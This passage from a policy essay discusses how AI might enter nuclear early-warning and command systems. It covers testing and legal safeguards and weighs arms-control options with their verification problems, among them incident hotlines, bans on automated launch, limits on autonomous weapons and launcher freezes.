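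Testers therefore have to look for failures deliberately. They could feed the software simulated data on attacks, unusual sunlight and research rockets, or have hackers try to deceive it. A fail-safe review examines the whole system, including the people, for ways that weapons could be used by mistake or without authority. CNAS wants reviews of the US arsenal to take account of AI, and wants specific criteria for when and how a person must be involved. The review could also confirm that officers can still see each sensor's own data.

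The main drawback is delay, which matters most to a government that thinks it is behind. But the tests also benefit a rival, since it would suffer from a false alarm, and it has little reason to see them as a buildup. It might still worry that better warning would make the other state more confident about launching on warning.

A government could also share its testing methods with its rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival's weapons to go off by accident. Methods for finding errors in warning software would be harder to share, because a description of what fools one side's system might help someone fool the other's. General advice, such as keeping test data out of live displays, would be much less risky to share.

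### Putting the limits into law

A law can protect these measures from officials in a hurry. Section 1638 of the 2025 US defence act, the statement of policy on human action in carrying out nuclear orders, sets no standard for testing the software that warns the president. Congress could add a ban on spending for automated launch and require an independent review before AI enters the warning system.

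Binding rules would make the system somewhat less flexible. A badly written rule might block useful software, such as a program that spots failing sensors, or force engineers to keep using a test after better ones exist. Congress could reduce that problem by setting the result a test must achieve and leaving the method to specialists.

A law is also somewhat more credible abroad than a speech, because repealing it takes a public vote. But rivals couldn't inspect classified systems to check that the Pentagon was obeying it, so they probably wouldn't relax much. The law would matter more inside the Pentagon, where the board that Hegseth created to speed up AI can waive any requirement not set by law. An officer who wanted another month of testing could cite the law, and the board couldn't waive it.

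## What could rivals agree on, and how could they check it?

A rival can't see whether the Pentagon obeys such a law, and letting it look could itself be dangerous. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think this danger is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. They find the rarity of such deals puzzling because two rivals could both benefit by negotiating the outcome that arming would bring and saving the money. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain it, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

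Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. An agreement has to allow enough inspection to expose cheating but not enough to help an attacker, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries therefore never got the reassurance they wanted about the programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't trust Germany without them. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

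Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Leaving out a discount for delay, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects the programme if it hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for complying, *G* is the gain from getting the weapon, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss for a state that cheats, since it forfeits the reward if it is caught or if it succeeds and reveals the weapon.

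Suppose the reward is 20, the gain 50 and the cost 1. If a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of success, the other side must detect at least 31 per cent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 40 per cent, that minimum rises to 92 per cent. A state that couldn't safely allow inspections that detect more than 60 per cent of unfinished attempts could make a deal about the slower programme, which has the 20 per cent chance, but not about the faster one.

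### Checking software

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons with a similar effect, because ships are large and look different from anything civilian. Software for nuclear warning or command is hard to monitor because engineers can change it quickly, it may resemble commercial software, and it runs in places full of other secrets.

Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish the Soviet Union's banned SS-20 from its permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how they did this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for predicting how an AI system will behave. Researchers are trying to do this by studying the system's internal workings, but their methods don't yet give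 answers that all experts would accept.

A state could let inspectors read its code, but the code of a warning system may reveal how to fool it. Inspectors also couldn't be sure that the system was still running the version they had read. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string calculated from a program, would change if anyone altered the program, but it would help only if the inspectors trusted the machine that calculated it.

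Training is probably the easiest part of advanced AI to monitor, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, monitors might need records of how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. But the same records could reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computers in a war. Monitoring training would also miss much of what matters for nuclear command, since a warning program may need little training, and an army could later use a declared commercial model to choose targets.

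Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

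*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that tools that improve monitoring can make agreements harder to reach if they also make espionage more effective. AI that can spot an undeclared data centre may also be able to extract military secrets from records that seemed harmless when a state handed them over. Daley suggests that specialists should test what each monitoring method detects and what secrets it could expose before governments settle their positions. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades.

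States usually limit weapons only after someone has them. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019), a working paper revised in May 2026, attributes this to secrecy. A state that is ahead hides its work so that others can't copy it, but its rivals hide theirs too, so it can't tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Early limits appeal mainly to a state that suspects its lead will be short. American officials who believe they are far ahead in military AI will therefore see little reason to bargain, but if their lead is only a few months, Canfil's argument implies that they should.

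Perry World House lists the wish to stay flexible among the obstacles to agreement, citing Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*. But it thinks people often overstate such obstacles. Armed forces absorb AI slowly, so an agreement made now wouldn't be out of date within months. Companies developed much of the technology, so some testing standards are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing a classified programme.

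### What each proposal would restrict

An agreement can be useful without limiting any weapons. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi use "arms control" in its original, broad sense, which covers all military cooperation between possible enemies that is meant to make both safer. The table starts with the proposals that seem easiest to agree on.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What a rival could observe | How a party could cheat |
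| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notices and hotlines | Nothing | Whether the other side calls and answers | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident |
| Shared definition of human control | The meaning of other promises | Published doctrine and some exercises | Follow it only on paper |
| Ban on automated launch | Machines that can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision | Very little, apart from some tests | Build the system secretly and leave it off |
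| No interference with nuclear command | Cyber and physical attacks on warning and command | Damage, and satellites that come too close | Hide in a network and wait |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Some weapons that choose targets themselves | The hardware, and some behaviour in battle | Change the software |
| Freeze on nuclear launchers | The number of silos, submarine tubes, mobile launchers and bombers | Most of them, by satellite | Hide mobile launchers |

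### Incident notices and hotlines

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of each other and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also required advance warning of dangerous activities at sea, but it didn't limit the size of either navy. Officers from the two navies met regularly to go through complaints, even in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad.

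The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see when someone aimed a gun at his ship. Both navies also benefited immediately, since neither wanted to lose a ship by accident. An agreement about AI incidents would also benefit both sides immediately, but they couldn't check compliance just by watching each other. A state that finds strange software in its network can't see whether someone sent it deliberately, and the sender may not know what its own system has done.

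Missile launches are easier to handle this way. A 1988 agreement commits Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Acton and colleagues warn that China's new early-warning system might mistake an American missile test for an attack, and a similar agreement with Beijing would make that less likely. But a notice has to reach the radar crews. Norway told Russia in advance about the scientific rocket that caused the 1995 alarm, and the message never got to them.

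The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals' conduct easier to understand without limiting their weapons. Lonergan notes that it wouldn't restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed adding a dedicated military hotline, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The first country could then call to explain that the action was an accident or that nobody had authorised it.

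The call can be informative even though the caller might be lying. Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that an intrusion into its network was deliberate. It expects a call 80 per cent of the time after an accident, and 40 per cent of the time after a real attack, when the call would be a lie. Its estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate should then fall to 33 per cent if the call comes and rise to 75 per cent if it doesn't.

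A hotline can therefore make matters worse if one side expects a prompt call and the other can't make one. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. An American officer who knew this would read less into the silence, but the hotline would still give him little help. The two governments could agree in advance on a short holding message that a duty officer could send without approval, saying only that his side had noticed the event and was looking into it.

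### A shared definition of human control

Jiang also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they can't use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. The two countries also use the term "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. Su and colleagues write that in China it refers mainly to software and applications. In the United States it covers the whole infrastructure for warning, planning, deciding and directing forces. A rule about AI "in nuclear command" might therefore apply to many more American systems than Chinese ones.

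Governments might make more progress by listing particular actions than by defining a concept. They could agree, for example, that an officer must look at data from two separate sensors before anyone tells the leader that an attack is under way. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposes stricter measures, including physically separating AI that helps with warning from the systems that can order a launch, and keeping AI out of choosing nuclear targets. He also suggests that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.

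Outsiders couldn't check most of this, but they could compare the reports with published doctrine and their own spies' findings. A report found to be false would damage the government that wrote it. A definition also helps a government that intends to comply, because its engineers would know what to build and its officers could object to a system that broke the rule.

Negotiators risk spending years on a definition and then choosing one so vague that everybody already meets it. A short list covering only warning and launch orders would be more useful than a long text on military AI in general.

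### A ban on automated launch

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over nuclear use, through coordinated action or a binding agreement. A ban on automated launch would be the narrowest treaty of this kind, but it would be nearly impossible to check. In 1984 American intelligence tracked the flight test of the Soviet command missile and mistook it for an ordinary test. A state could keep an automated launch system switched off for years, and the bunkers that inspectors would have to visit are among the places an attacker would most like to know about.

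In Coe and Vaynman's model, though, a deal needs less monitoring when cheating is less tempting. If the gain in the earlier example were 10 instead of 50, a state with a 20 per cent chance of success would expect to gain 1 by cheating and lose 4, even if nobody was watching. Most leaders don't want to hand over the decision to launch, so they would probably gain little or even lose by secretly building a machine to make it. A ban among such leaders could hold without inspections.

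A binding ban on automated nuclear launch would be least reliable in the most important case, that of a ruler who wanted such a system only to retaliate after his death and could build it in secret. Even so, other states would give up almost nothing by accepting it, and the ban would make it harder for a later government to threaten its rivals openly with an automated launch. Governments should not relax any other precaution because of the ban.

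### Leaving nuclear command systems alone

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, presents Jiang's proposals alongside those of Melanie Sisson, a Brookings senior fellow. Both took part in a US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or its most important infrastructure. Jiang would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by mid-September.

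Their rules are narrower than a promise to leave nuclear command systems alone, because a general could still order an attack himself. The victim also couldn't tell from the damage whether a person or a program had started it. The rules mainly benefit the state that follows them, since its own software is less likely to start a nuclear crisis, so it would have reason to follow them even if its rival didn't.

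A full ban on interference would go further, but espionage would make it hard to agree on and to check. A hacker who wants to read messages on a command network and one who wants to shut it down both begin by breaking in, and they may leave similar traces. States won't give up reading each other's messages, so the ban would have to allow spying and prohibit only damaging or altering anything. A state that found an intruder in its network might not learn which kind it was until too late.

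The temptation to cheat is also much stronger than with automated launch. A state that could disable a rival's command system at the start of a war might save millions of its own people, so its planners won't want to rule out such an attack. Satellites that also serve conventional forces would be especially hard to protect, since few commanders would spare one that was guiding missiles towards their ships.

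Space is the most promising place to start, because states can track satellites. They could agree to keep their satellites a certain distance from each other's nuclear warning satellites. A breach would be visible before any damage occurred, giving the victim time to ask what was happening. The rule wouldn't stop interference from lasers or jammers on the ground. A promise to stay out of each other's computer networks would be less useful, but it would give a government that found an intruder something specific to complain about, ideally in private and before a crisis. The promise would do harm if anyone treated it as a substitute for better defences.

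### Limits on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. The decision could lead to an international agreement, but it doesn't commit anyone to a binding one.

Most states wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives Stop Killer Robots' count midway through the conference. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments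 can block what most of the others want. The reluctant states, which *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes as countries that have the technology, would also give up the most under a ban.

A complete ban on military AI is unlikely to work because the technology is too widespread, but CNAS (2022) argues that states could ban or regulate particular uses. It notes that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has held so far, while attempts to stop the bombing of cities and unrestricted submarine warfare failed. The comparison isn't encouraging, because armies could do without blinding lasers, but a drone in Ukraine that can't steer itself through jamming may be useless.

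Observers could sometimes tell that a drone was choosing its own target, for example if it kept pursuing targets after jamming cut its radio link. They could also examine crashed drones. But the same drone can fly with a pilot one day and without one the next, so counting drones would be a poor way to check compliance. Limits on where armies use autonomous weapons would be easier to check. A rule that kept armed drones away from a rival's mobile nuclear launchers and warning radars would address the nuclear danger directly, and the rival could use its radars to watch for violations.

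The Geneva text is unlikely to do this, because the convention covers conventional weapons and its members mostly want to protect civilians and soldiers. Even a non-binding text could help armed forces that mean to follow it, by giving their lawyers a standard for reviewing new weapons purchases.

### New limits on nuclear forces

Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. The first US-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites rather than inspectors. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their strategic launchers at present numbers, which governments could also check mostly by satellite. By his figures, Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 96 between them.

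The freeze would still let states expand their arsenals. China's 550 launchers include empty silos, which it could fill without adding a launcher. States could also put more warheads on their existing missiles. A state with 400 missiles that each carry one warhead but have room for three could add 800 warheads without breaking the agreement. Inspectors could count the warheads on a sample of missiles, as they did under New START, but states would have to let a rival's inspectors onto their nuclear bases.

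Neither the United States nor China has an obvious reason to accept the present numbers. China would have to stop well below the American total while the United States kept building its Golden Dome missile defence, and the United States would have to face two large nuclear rivals. A freeze on launchers also wouldn't restrict the software that might find them. If Chinese leaders are expanding their arsenal because they fear that AI and better sensors will expose their weapons, they would want limits on those sensors or on missile defence in return, and sensors would be much harder to count than launchers.

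Limits on large arsenals are easier to verify because a few hidden weapons matter less. Forty hidden launchers would add 5 per cent to a force of 800 but double a force of 40. Coe and Vaynman similarly say that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. With small arsenals, cheating matters more and inspection is also riskier, since an inspector who learned where 40 launchers were hidden would know where nearly the whole deterrent was. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* predicts that this will complicate any agreement in South Asia or the Middle East. It also questions whether another false alarm would push governments to negotiate, because it isn't obvious that the Cold War alarms did.

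If other checks failed, a launcher freeze would still hold for the launchers that satellites could see. None of the AI proposals can offer a similar safeguard. A rival would also have time to respond to new silos and submarines, because they take years to build.

### One negotiation or two?

Perry World House thinks talks about AI could also help reduce nuclear risk. Nuclear diplomacy has stalled, but worry about AI has created some momentum for cooperation, and both Washington and Beijing want to be seen as leaders on AI. Perry World House argues that rivals may find it easier to agree on issues where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other issues in either field.

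Recent history gives this some support. In July 2024 China broke off nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. Four months later Xi and Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was small, but it came out of a conversation about AI while the nuclear talks were suspended.

The same episode shows the risk of formally linking the two subjects. If progress on AI had depended on progress in the nuclear talks, the quarrel over Taiwan would probably have stopped both. Suppose a nuclear agreement is worth 5 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, while an agreement on AI incidents is worth 1 and has a 60 per cent chance. If they are pursued separately, their combined expected value is 1.6. If neither can pass without the other and their chances are independent, both pass only 12 per cent of the time, and the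 expected value falls to 0.72. Linking them makes sense only if it raises the chance of a joint agreement to at least about 27 per cent, for instance because one side would give up something on AI to gain something on missiles.

In principle, the United States might accept limits on AI-assisted tracking of mobile launchers in return for a halt to Chinese silo building. Silo construction is visible, so the United States could easily check that China had stopped. But China would find it almost impossible to check that the United States was keeping to its limits, and would have to take this on trust.

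Russia makes a joint negotiation harder still. It has the largest nuclear arsenal but isn't one of the leaders in AI, so nuclear talks and AI talks would naturally involve different countries. The nuclear aims of the United States, Russia and China may also be impossible to reconcile. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wanted as many as the United States, no numbers would satisfy both unless China had none. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three nuclear peers. Kimball fears that five-sided talks would lead to inaction, and wants the United States to start separate talks with Russia and China immediately.

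Zhang (2026) proposed a more modest plan in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, written the day before the three leaders were due to meet on 19 November. He argued that they should agree on principles, tell their experts to begin negotiating, and leave warhead numbers for later. That would at least test whether they wanted the same thing. Trump had said he wanted to discuss "denuclearization", while Beijing spoke of "strategic stability", which can cover missile defence as well as warheads.

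China's government is also better organized than the American one to negotiate over AI and nuclear weapons together. AsiaOne reports that China's foreign ministry handles both in the same department, while in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share responsibility for AI. American officials would have to decide who speaks for the country before they could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other.

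A looser connection would avoid most of these problems. The same duty officers could pass on notices of missile tests and of AI incidents, since both kinds of notice are meant to stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The two sides could negotiate limits on launchers separately, as fast as politics allowed, and the telephone line would not depend on their success.
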